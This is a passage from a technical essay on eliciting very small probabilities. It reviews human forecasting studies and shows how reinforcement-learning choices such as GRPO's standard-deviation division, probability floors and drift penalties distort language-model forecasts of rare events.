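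How people learn about a risk also matters. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on choices between gambles. When researchers describe the odds, people tend to choose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they are. Most studies find the opposite tendency when people learn the odds by trying each gamble repeatedly.

Arithmetic explains part of the second result. If a gamble has a 1% chance of a large loss and 100 people each try it 20 times, about 82 will never see the loss. The other 18 will see it in at least 5% of their tries. The loss rate across the whole group will average 1%, but most members will have seen nothing to make them worry.

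Maier and colleagues point out that anyone able to think about the probability of human extinction is alive and so has never experienced it. Forecasters must rely on descriptions, which tend to make people overweight a risk, while a lifetime without a catastrophe encourages them to ignore it. These errors may not cancel out, and a forecaster can't easily tell which is larger.

In their own experiment, 157 people made 100 choices between a safe gamble that could win a penny and a risky one that could win ten pence but had a 5% chance of ending all further earnings. Participants took far fewer risks when this "extinction" also wiped out their past winnings. Halfway through, they chose the risky gamble about 10% of the time in that version, compared with 47% when they kept their past winnings. So people can respond sensibly to a catastrophic risk when someone tells them its size. But 5% is not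 a tiny probability, and the participants didn't have to estimate it.

Another common error is to give the parts of a risk probabilities that add up to more than the whole. A forecaster might put extinction from any cause at 1%, but when asked about each cause separately, say 0.6% for AI, 0.4% for engineered pandemics, 0.3% for nuclear war and 0.2% for everything else, which totals 1.5%. Each cause seems more plausible when the forecaster considers it by itself, so a longer list of causes can produce a larger total.

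### Checking a yearly risk against a ten-year risk

People also fail to adjust their forecasts enough for the length of time involved. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, then:

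Risk over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^T

A yearly risk of 1% becomes 63.4% over a century. Someone who adds the yearly risks gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance of happening next year and a 0.3% chance in the next ten years. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% would give 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, over the decade. The two answers are consistent only if the forecaster expects the yearly risk to average about 0.02% after the first year. A forecaster with no reason to expect that drop should change one of the answers.

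The organiser can point out the contradiction, but can't tell from it which answer is wrong. Raising the ten-year figure to 1% would resolve it, and so would lowering the yearly figure to 0.03%. Answers of 0.001% a year and 0.01% a decade would pass the same check, though they are a hundred times lower than 0.1% and 1%. Coherence checks can therefore catch careless forecasters without showing whether consistent forecasts are accurate.

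The public survey contains a likely example of this error. The median chance of extinction from nuclear war was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. A constant risk that reached 1% by 2030 would reach about 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. (Medians needn't be as consistent as one person's answers, and many people probably answered in whole percentages.)

### What an hour of training achieved

The best evidence that training improves forecasts comes from the IARPA tournaments. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four of them, held between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to a training module or an untrained control group. The module took less than an hour and taught principles such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Each year, the volunteers chose which of 100 to 150 questions to forecast,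 such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

Trained forecasters' Brier scores were consistently 6% to 11% better than the control group's. Assignment was random, so the training very likely caused the improvement. That is a good result for an hour's work, though Chang and colleagues could not say which parts of the module helped. Practice and cognitive ability also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

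This result is weak evidence about probabilities below 1%, because the IARPA tournaments mostly avoided rare events. The Brier score would also have hidden any effect on rarer events. If untrained forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.2, a 6% improvement lowers it by 0.012. Teaching someone to say 0.1% instead of 1% when the true probability is 0.1% lowers the expected score on that question by only 0.000081, about 150 times less. Training could therefore produce the whole measured improvement even if forecasters still overestimated every rare risk by a factor of ten.

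The module's advice to start from a base rate is also harder to follow for unprecedented events. Chang and colleagues apply it to the US claim, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had or probably had nuclear weapons, about 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of countries in the Middle East did. These figures differ by a factor of four, but any of them should have made analysts doubt a claim of near certainty. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count, and forecasters who choose different comparisons can easily reach probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

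Forecasters of rare events also see too few outcomes to learn from repeated feedback, which improved calibration in several of the earlier studies that Chang and colleagues review. In that research, simply telling people about their biases took the fewest resources but was the least effective method.

### What rounding loses

In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) tested how much information people's exact numbers contain. If forecasters can't tell 63% from 60%, rounding 63% to 60% should not make their forecasts less accurate. The researchers rounded 764,448 forecasts, which 1,718 people had made on 288 questions in the IARPA tournaments, to various degrees and checked whether accuracy fell.

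The rounding followed the vague language that US intelligence analysts use. A phrase such as "we judge" means only that something is probably true. Analysts may also express low, moderate or high confidence, or choose from seven phrases for different degrees of likelihood. Rounding forecasts to match these expressions consistently made them less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short deadlines or particular types of question.

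The forecasters whose extra precision improved their accuracy most tended to be more skilled and experienced, to have more training, and to put in more effort. Numeracy and education mattered less. Friedman and colleagues conclude that people can learn to make finer distinctions, although a correlation with training and experience is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

Coarse categories are especially bad for rare events. If seven phrases divide the scale equally, the lowest covers everything from 0% to about 14%, and a reader who takes the midpoint will read a forecast of 0.1% as 7%. If 0.1% was right, the excess loss is 0.067 under the log score, about three times the loss from saying 60% for a fair coin. Under the Brier score, the excess loss is only 0.005, half the loss from the coin forecast. In 2015 the US Director of National Intelligence ordered that the phrases cover unequal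 ranges, so that analysts could be more precise about extreme probabilities.

But precision is useful only if forecasters know enough to justify it. The rounding study is evidence that forecasters can distinguish 60% from 70%, but it doesn't show whether anyone can distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%. Testing that in the same way would require far more questions, because so few of the events would happen.

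### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The nearest thing to a human test on slow, infrequent events began in 1988. Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people that year, and 34 people in 1997, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes of borders and successful secessions. Participants counted as experts if the subject was a substantial part of their professional work. The last forecasts resolved in 2022:

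| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for each time span | 42 | 40 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

On proliferation, the experts clearly did better than the non-experts. They also beat a forecast that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but expertise made no significant difference.

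So some people can forecast uncommon events decades ahead, which sceptics had said was impossible. But the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests, because that figure treats 126 combinations of country and time span as separate pieces of evidence. The time spans overlap, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea appear in both the 1988 and the 1997 questions, so the three countries account for five changes. The researchers also chose countries where change was plausible, and they describe the period as placid.

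The main problem for tiny probabilities was the answer scale, which went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers told participants to round down to zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and a forecaster who thought the chance was 4% gave the same answer as one who thought it was 0.004%. For the log score, the researchers changed every zero to 1%. Tetlock and colleagues say they should have used a continuous scale.

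The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat over four periods, which allows another check on time spans. The table compares each group's average forecasts with what its ten-year forecast would imply if the risk were constant:

| Period | Experts said | Constant risk implies | Non-experts said | Constant risk implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
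| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The proliferation experts' forecasts fit the formula very well, while the non-experts' forecasts rise much too slowly. Some of the non-experts' shortfall may come from averaging. If half a group says 0% for every period and the other half says 26% for ten years, the group's ten-year average is 13%, and its average for longer periods can never exceed 50%. Still, forecasters in the main part of the study also tended to raise their longer-range forecasts too little when they had started at 10% or more. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula there too.

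The experts also scored better on nuclear war, because they had given it a lower probability and it did not happen. If it had happened by 2007, that one event would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average Brier penalty of 0.85 on the two forecasts that have resolved, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the ranking will reverse after any shock that top forecasters had dismissed more readily than everyone else.

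### Practice in simulated worlds

Karger and colleagues suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise on probabilities below 1%. Trainees would also learn to distinguish stable systems, which return to normal after a disturbance, from unstable ones, in which a small disturbance can quickly grow out of control.

The organiser of a simulation can run it many times to find out the true probability of a disaster. If the disaster happens in 2,000 of a million runs, its probability is 0.2%, give or take about 0.01 percentage points. The organiser can then tell a trainee who said 2% that the forecast was ten times too high. Detecting that error in real-world forecasts would take the results of hundreds of questions. Trainees could also go through many simulated disasters, gaining experience they can't get from real catastrophes.

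Whether the skill would carry over to real risks is much less clear. A simulation has fixed rules that its designer knows, while disagreements about AI are mostly about what the rules are. Someone could learn to judge simulated epidemics perfectly and still be wrong about AI by a factor of a hundred. Training could even do harm if designers make disasters common so that trainees see enough of them, because trainees may then expect too many disasters elsewhere.

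### Comparisons, steps and thresholds

Morris also proposes asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Psychologists use similar comparisons to measure how people perceive loudness or brightness. In a comment on the proposal, Stan Pinsent suggests asking for the order of magnitude first, for example whether the risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. His method would not depend on how much people know about lightning.

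Either method could repeat the problem from the public survey, where a list of known risks may have caused the large drop in answers. Organisers could test for this by starting some forecasters at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in a million. If the two groups' final answers were far apart, they would reflect the starting point more than any belief about the risk.

Decomposition splits a rare event into steps whose probabilities are easier to judge. Suppose a disaster requires a dangerous system (20%), a failure of control (10%) and a failed response (5%), where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred. The total is 0.1%, but forecasters do not have to estimate any number below 5%. Early steps may also resolve soon enough to score, as in conditional trees.

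The errors multiply too, so if each of the three probabilities is twice as high as it should be, the result is eight times too high. People who are unsure also tend to give answers near 50%, and someone who says 50% for each of five steps will get 3%, however small the real risk is. But if a forecaster considers only one route to disaster, the estimate will leave out the risk from the others and may be too low.

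Decomposition can also show whether forecasters have understood the question. The XPT's definition of extinction requires the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Vasco Grilo, another reader who responded to Morris, suspects that many forecasters were imagining the loss of 99% to 99.99%. Grilo recommends asking about a series of intermediate losses and expects this to produce much lower estimates of extinction.

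A more modest approach is to ask forecasters only whether the risk exceeds the threshold for a decision. An official who will order a precaution at any risk above 0.3% doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.02% or 0.002%. This question is easier and avoids false precision. But officials with other thresholds would learn little from the answer, and forecasters may anchor on the threshold. To check, an organiser could ask a random half of a large panel whether the risk exceeds 0.1% and the other half whether it exceeds 1%. If more people said yes to 1% than to 0.1%, the thresholds would probably be influencing the answers.

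According to Morris, some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger one. Pinsent replies that forecasters probably err mostly by going too high, because people rarely think about one-in-100-million events and use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If so, a forecast of 0.000001% will seldom be far too low. The odds survey gives some reason to doubt this, since people readily gave tiny numbers once they had seen a few examples.

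In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute said it was testing new ways to elicit tiny probabilities, and planned to check forecasters for contradictions and test their accuracy in simulated worlds. In September 2024 its research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." The institute does not appear to have published the results of any such test on experts or superforecasters. No one seems to have published even the simplest experiment, which would randomly assign these groups to answer the XPT's extinction questions in percentages or in odds.

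## How can the training procedure push an AI forecaster's small probabilities off target?

A language model can practise on far more forecasting questions than any person. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, then added 100,000 questions written by software in a second round. With that many outcomes, a model could in principle learn how often 1% events happen. But one common way of using the scores to update the model pushes forecasts of rare events towards zero, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper.

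### How a model learns from outcomes

Developers use questions that resolved after the model's original training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. For each question:

1. The model reads the question, along with news from before a chosen date, and writes several separate answers that each end in a probability. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
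2. A program scores each probability against the outcome. The result, arranged so that higher is better, is called the reward. The negative of the Brier score is a common choice.
3. The program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which a model keeps training daily on the outcomes of real events. The method works on ordinary questions. Turtel and colleagues' best system, which combined seven forecasts per question from a fairly small model, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the same model before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices scored much better, at 0.151.

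Many developers carry out the third step with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers by one model to the same question. How strongly it reinforces an answer depends on the answer's advantage:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek developed GRPO for mathematics, where the division can help. If only one of 32 attempts at a hard problem is right, dividing raises that attempt's advantage from 0.97 to 5.6, so the model learns more from a rare success. A simpler version leaves the division out:

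Advantage = reward − group average

### Why a rare "yes" has to count for more

As the recipe for asymmetric rules showed, raising a report slightly above q improves the score at a rate of (1 − q) × weight(q) if the event happens and worsens it at a rate of q × weight(q) if it does not. The weight cancels, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is (1 − q)/q. At a report of 1%, a "yes" outcome therefore pushes the forecast up 99 times as hard as a "no" pushes it down, and at 0.1%, 999 times as hard. This ratio is the same for the Brier score, the log score and every other proper rule that gives q some weight.

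If the event's true probability is p, the average push is:

p(1 − q) × weight(q) − (1 − p)q × weight(q) = (p − q) × weight(q)

The average push on the model's forecast q is zero only when q equals the true probability p. Out of 100 questions about events with a 1% chance, about 99 resolve "no" and push the forecast down, while one resolves "yes" and pushes it up. When the model forecasts 1%, the upward push is 99 times as strong as each downward push, so they cancel out.

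The balance holds only on average. A batch of 64 such questions has a 53% chance of containing no "yes" at all, in which case every push is downward and only a later batch can bring the forecast back up. Anything that shrinks the rare upward push relative to the frequent downward ones will make the forecast settle below the true probability.

### What the division does

Suppose a model gives three forecasts for the same event: 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. With a Brier reward, these are their advantages:

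| Forecast | "No", without division | "Yes", without division | "No", with division | "Yes", with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.00009 | −0.00991 | +1.11 | −1.23 |
| 1% | +0.00002 | +0.00002 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1.5% | −0.00011 | +0.00989 | −1.31 | +1.22 |

Without the division, the gap between the advantages of the lowest and highest forecasts is 99 times as large after a "yes" as after a "no". With the division, the two gaps are almost the same. If the event's true probability is 1%, only the 1% forecast has a positive average advantage without the division. With it, the average advantages are +1.09 for the 0.5% forecast, +0.20 for 1% and −1.29 for 1.5%, so training favours the lowest forecast.

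The same thing happens whenever the forecasts cluster tightly around some q. The standard deviation of their rewards is then roughly the spread of the forecasts multiplied by the steepness of the reward. Dividing by it cancels the steepness, and every push ends up about the same size. The average push becomes proportional to:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The average push is downward for any event with a probability below one half, whatever the model's current forecast. For a 1% event, there are 99 downward pushes for every upward push of equal strength, so the forecast moves towards zero. Absolute error, the improper rule that rewards reports of 0 or 1, gives exactly the same pushes. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns a proper rule into something close to absolute error, and switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't help.

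### How far the target moves

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version of this result. For a yes/no question, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would get if the event happened, and σ₀ the same quantity if it did not. With large groups and a negligible constant, GRPO with the division pushes the model as if the event's probability were:

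Effective target = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

This is the tilted report with an outcome weight of w = σ₀/σ₁. When forecasts cluster at 1%, the weight is 1/99, so if the true probability is 1%, training pushes the forecaster toward about 0.01%.

More generally, for tightly clustered forecasts the effective odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast:

| True probability | Forecasts clustered at | Effective target |
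|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 70% | 2.3% |

As the forecasts fall, the target falls further, so a model whose forecast has fallen from 1% to 0.1% is still above its current target. In the last row, the model's forecasts start far too high and the target is slightly above the true probability, but the forecasts will eventually fall below the true probability.

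These figures assume that the forecasts are close together. If they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no tilt, so the distortion appears only once the model begins to settle on an answer. Real groups are also small, often 4 to 16 answers. The group of three in the table behaved much as the formula predicts, but if every answer in a group is exactly 1%, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

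The constant can also matter at very small probabilities. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.000001. For Brier rewards and forecasts around 0.1% with a spread of 0.01 percentage points, this reduces the imbalance from a factor of 999 to about 167, which is still severe. The proof also assumes that the model's evidence is fixed, but in practice each answer may draw on different news articles.

Ye and colleagues also caution that, on questions with more than two outcomes, the distortion can flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes rather than make the forecast more extreme. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model's forecasts are centred on those numbers but vary mainly in how they split 90% between the first two. With a Brier reward, the effective target for the least likely outcome is about 23%. The formula gives only the direction of the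 next update, not where a whole training run will end.

### What happened in experiments

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They trained a minimal model to choose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category, using the log score as the reward. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Trained this way, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. Without the division, it was almost perfectly calibrated.

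They then trained a real language model, with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

| | Calibration error, with division | Calibration error, without | Percentage correct, with division | Percentage correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
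| Simulated questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Percentage correct hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the problem. But discrimination got worse, because the model gave the same 1% to categories with very different true probabilities. Two other training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, PPO and RLOO, also gave well-calibrated forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec also tested a limit on how far each update can move the model, another common feature of these algorithms, and found that it caused no bias.

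Neither experiment is much help in judging forecasts of events rarer than 1%, because the models could not report anything lower. Strong effects are naturally rare in the gene data, but the researchers balanced the dataset so that half the answers were "yes".

Turtel and colleagues saw the same tendency on Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. For a question on whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's output described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges, though a lower share isn't necessarily better, since some questions warrant extreme forecasts. Removing the division also led the model to sometimes drift into gibberish or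 switch between English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for this.

AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues built, leaves the division out. It trains GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model, to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves. Each forecast gets its own Brier reward once the outcome is known, so 1,028 Polymarket events provided 3,965 training tasks. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which makes them higher than the usual yes/no scores:

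| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo test | FutureX test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, trained on several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles to find out where the improvement came from. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those AlphaBet had found improved either model's score by only about 0.015. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the step that the division distorts.

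They also trained versions that differed only in whether they used the division:

| Reward | Brier score, with division | Brier score, without | Unusable answers, with division | Unusable answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Both versions with the division scored worse than the model had before training. Under the Brier reward, about half of the difference comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. The log reward gives a cleaner comparison because both versions produced few unusable answers, and the difference is still about 0.09. The division mainly hurt calibration by making forecasts too extreme, and it did not significantly change the share of correct top answers.

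This is good evidence that the division harms probability forecasts in practice. But most of the test questions had several possible outcomes, and Ye and colleagues did not report results for rare events separately. No one measured a forecast falling from 1% to 0.01% in these experiments, so that figure comes only from the mathematics.

Developers may also exclude rare events from training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a forecasting agent trained with GRPO and a Brier reward, using only questions priced between 10% and 90% on Polymarket. The agent's forecast for a 0.1% event therefore depends on how its training on much more uncertain questions generalizes.

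### Training towards a probability instead of an outcome

Dividing the advantages of all the answers to a question by a common factor doesn't bias the forecasts if the reward compares each one with a known probability. Every answer is then scored against the same number, so the division can't change which forecast scores best. Bias arises when the reward depends on how the question resolves, because the division rescales the advantages differently for yes and no.

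Training on a known probability also removes the noise of single outcomes. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to forecast the winners of American football games in progress. Rewarding it for the result of each game failed, partly because a single result is a noisy guide to the probability. They replaced the result with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position, and also prevented the training from altering the model's written reasoning. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

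Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), used Polymarket prices as the training target. Earlier attempts to train on outcomes had produced models that answered 50% to every question, a different failure from the slide towards 0 or 100%. Levy blamed this on noise in the outcomes, but had also kept GRPO's division. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping it and said that doing so weakened the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

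Neither past frequencies nor market prices work as training targets for most catastrophes, because there are too few past cases to count and the prices can't be trusted. For example, a model trained to match a market's 5% price on the return of Jesus Christ would learn the market's distortions.

### Floors under the forecast

The log score gives an infinite penalty when a forecaster assigns zero probability to something that happens. A training program can't use an infinite penalty, so developers set a floor on the probabilities it scores, as forecasting platforms do. In AlphaBet's log-reward runs, the program scored any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%, which capped the penalty at 6.9.

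All forecasts from zero up to the 0.1% floor earn the same reward if the event happens. Lowering a forecast from 0.1% to zero therefore loses nothing in that case and gains a little if the event doesn't happen. Ye and colleagues point out that this makes the floored score improper, and show that someone who believes the probability is below 0.1% does better by reporting zero.

The problem extends somewhat above the floor. Reporting zero has an expected penalty of 6.91p, while honestly reporting a small p has an expected penalty of about p − p ln p. Zero has the lower penalty whenever p is below about 0.27%, or roughly 2.7 times the floor, so a model that believes the probability is 0.2% would do better to report zero. With a floor of 1%, the same would be true of any belief below about 2.7%.

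A safer method is to raise any forecast below the floor to the floor before scoring it, whichever way the question resolves. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a floor of 0.1%. Forecasts of zero and 0.1% then always receive the same reward, so a model that believes the probability is 0.2% still gets the highest expected reward by forecasting 0.2%. But, as with the platforms' caps, all forecasts below the floor receive the same reward, so the reward can't be the source of any differences among the model's forecasts in that range.

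Some systems have much higher floors. One method that Ye and colleagues compared with AlphaBet limits every yes/no forecast to between 5% and 95%, so it would give human extinction next year at least a 5% chance.

The Brier score needs no floor, but its weak incentives at small probabilities matter more when something else is pulling on the forecast.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

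Many training programs subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of an earlier version. This helps to prevent a model from drifting into gibberish, but it also means that the model is no longer maximising the scoring rule alone. If the earlier version stays fixed and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each forecast with a probability proportional to:

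Starting probability of that forecast × e^(expected reward / β)

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and the starting model forecasts 1% nine times as often as 0.1%. Turtel and colleagues began with a β of 0.005. Under the Brier score, the correct forecast has an expected reward only 0.000081 higher, so even perfect training would make the model favor 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only e^(0.000081/0.005), or about 1.016, more than it did at the start. It would still forecast 1% about 8.9 times as often as 0.1%. Under the log score, the difference in expected reward is 0.0067, which would lower that ratio to about 2.3. The Brier score has a much larger effect when the model forecasts either 50% or 60% for a fair coin, where training would multiply the ratio of 50% forecasts to 60% forecasts by 7.4.

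The penalty does little to stop forecasts of common events from improving, but it keeps forecasts of rare events near their starting values. Whether those rare-event forecasts are too high or too low depends on the starting model. The calculation overstates the effect in Turtel and colleagues' own training, because they regularly replaced the earlier version of the model with the current one, so the penalty slowed changes in the forecasts but didn't permanently hold them near their starting values.

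AlphaBet does not use such a penalty. Turtel and colleagues left out both the penalty and the division in their 2026 experiments so that only the proper scoring rule would determine what the model learned.

### Rewards for a right answer

Developers train most reasoning models with a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers "no" to a question about an event with a 1% chance will be right 99% of the time, and it earns the same reward whether its estimate was 1%, 40% or zero. Like scoring by percentage correct, this reward gives the model no reason to state the 1%.

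Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence that the answer was right. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. Their reward adds a Brier term:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

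On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, the model trained only to be right answered 63.0% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. It would have got the same error by claiming 100% confidence every time. A model trained with the Brier term as well answered 62.1% correctly, and its calibration error was 0.03. The improvement carried over only in part to six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on. Its error there was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only to be right and 0.40 for the untrained model.

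The log score can't safely replace the Brier term in this reward. With the log score, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns zero. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to answer wrong on purpose. This is a problem for open questions, where a wrong answer is easy to find. On a yes/no question, the model still does best to choose the likelier side, because the only alternative is the less likely one.

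*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration, and proposes separating the two. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible model. Two goals can have the same best solution and still favor different changes to a model during training. In the HotpotQA experiment, any such conflict lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

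For rare events, the added Brier term only weakly rewards stating the right probability. If "no" has a 99.9% chance of being right, stating 99% confidence instead of 99.9% lowers the model's expected reward less than a ten-thousandth as much as answering "yes" would.

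## Does it matter which scoring rule an AI forecaster is trained on?

*Do Your Own Research* trained its agent on the Brier score, while *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log score. Every strictly proper rule rewards the same answer most, so the choice wouldn't matter for a perfect model with unlimited data. But real models train on a few thousand questions, so the rule affects which errors training corrects first.

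Without GRPO's division, the average push on a forecast is (p − q) × weight(q). With this formula, the Brier score pushes a forecast of 1% for a 0.1% event only about an eleventh as hard as a forecast of 60% for a fair coin, while the log score pushes it about twice as hard. So in theory, the log score should be the better reward for rare events.

### One model, five rewards

The most direct test appeared in August 2026 in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Turtel and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, trained the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B five times, each with a different strictly proper reward. All five runs used the same 7,076 questions on politics, business, science and sport, with deadlines 7 to 90 days away. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 2026. For each question, the model received summaries of earlier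 news articles and generated eight answers. Training lasted 200 steps, with 32 questions per step.

The five rewards tested were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast probability of the event. A beta-family score weights each threshold t in proportion to t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Beta(1,1) is the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. The two used as rewards were Beta(2,8), which puts more weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8), which concentrates it around 50%.

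They then tested each model on 965 other questions, with five answers to each. The last column of the table measures discrimination. It gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Reward used in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |
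| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |
| None (untrained model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |

Even the untrained model had some skill, since it beat the Brier score of 0.204 that a constant forecast at the test set's base rate of 28.5% would have had. Training improved the Brier score under all five rewards, and the 95% confidence interval for each improvement excludes zero. The log-trained and Brier-trained models' scores differ by only 0.0005, about a fortieth of the improvement either made with training.

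The ranking of the trained models also depends on how the answers are scored. When Turtel and colleagues scored one answer per question, the Beta(2,8) model had the best Brier score, log score and calibration error of the five models. When they counted all five answers, it came third on the Beta(2,8) score, behind the models trained on the log and Brier scores, so training on a rule did not reliably produce the best score on that rule.

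Beta(8,8) did worst on three of the four measures, with a calibration error about twice that of the log-trained model. That fits its design, since it has almost no weight at low and high thresholds and so does little to correct errors there. But this result comes from one training run, and the team kept the learning rate and other settings the same for every reward. Different settings might have suited Beta(8,8) better. (It also produced much the longest answers, averaging about 2,700 tokens compared with 360 for the spherical score.)

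### Repeating the training

Training involves chance, so the team repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each:

| | Log-trained | Brier-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.164, 0.164, 0.167 | 0.168, 0.167, 0.164 |
| Log score | −0.510, −0.510, −0.518 | −0.526, −0.527, −0.520 |
| Calibration error | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 |

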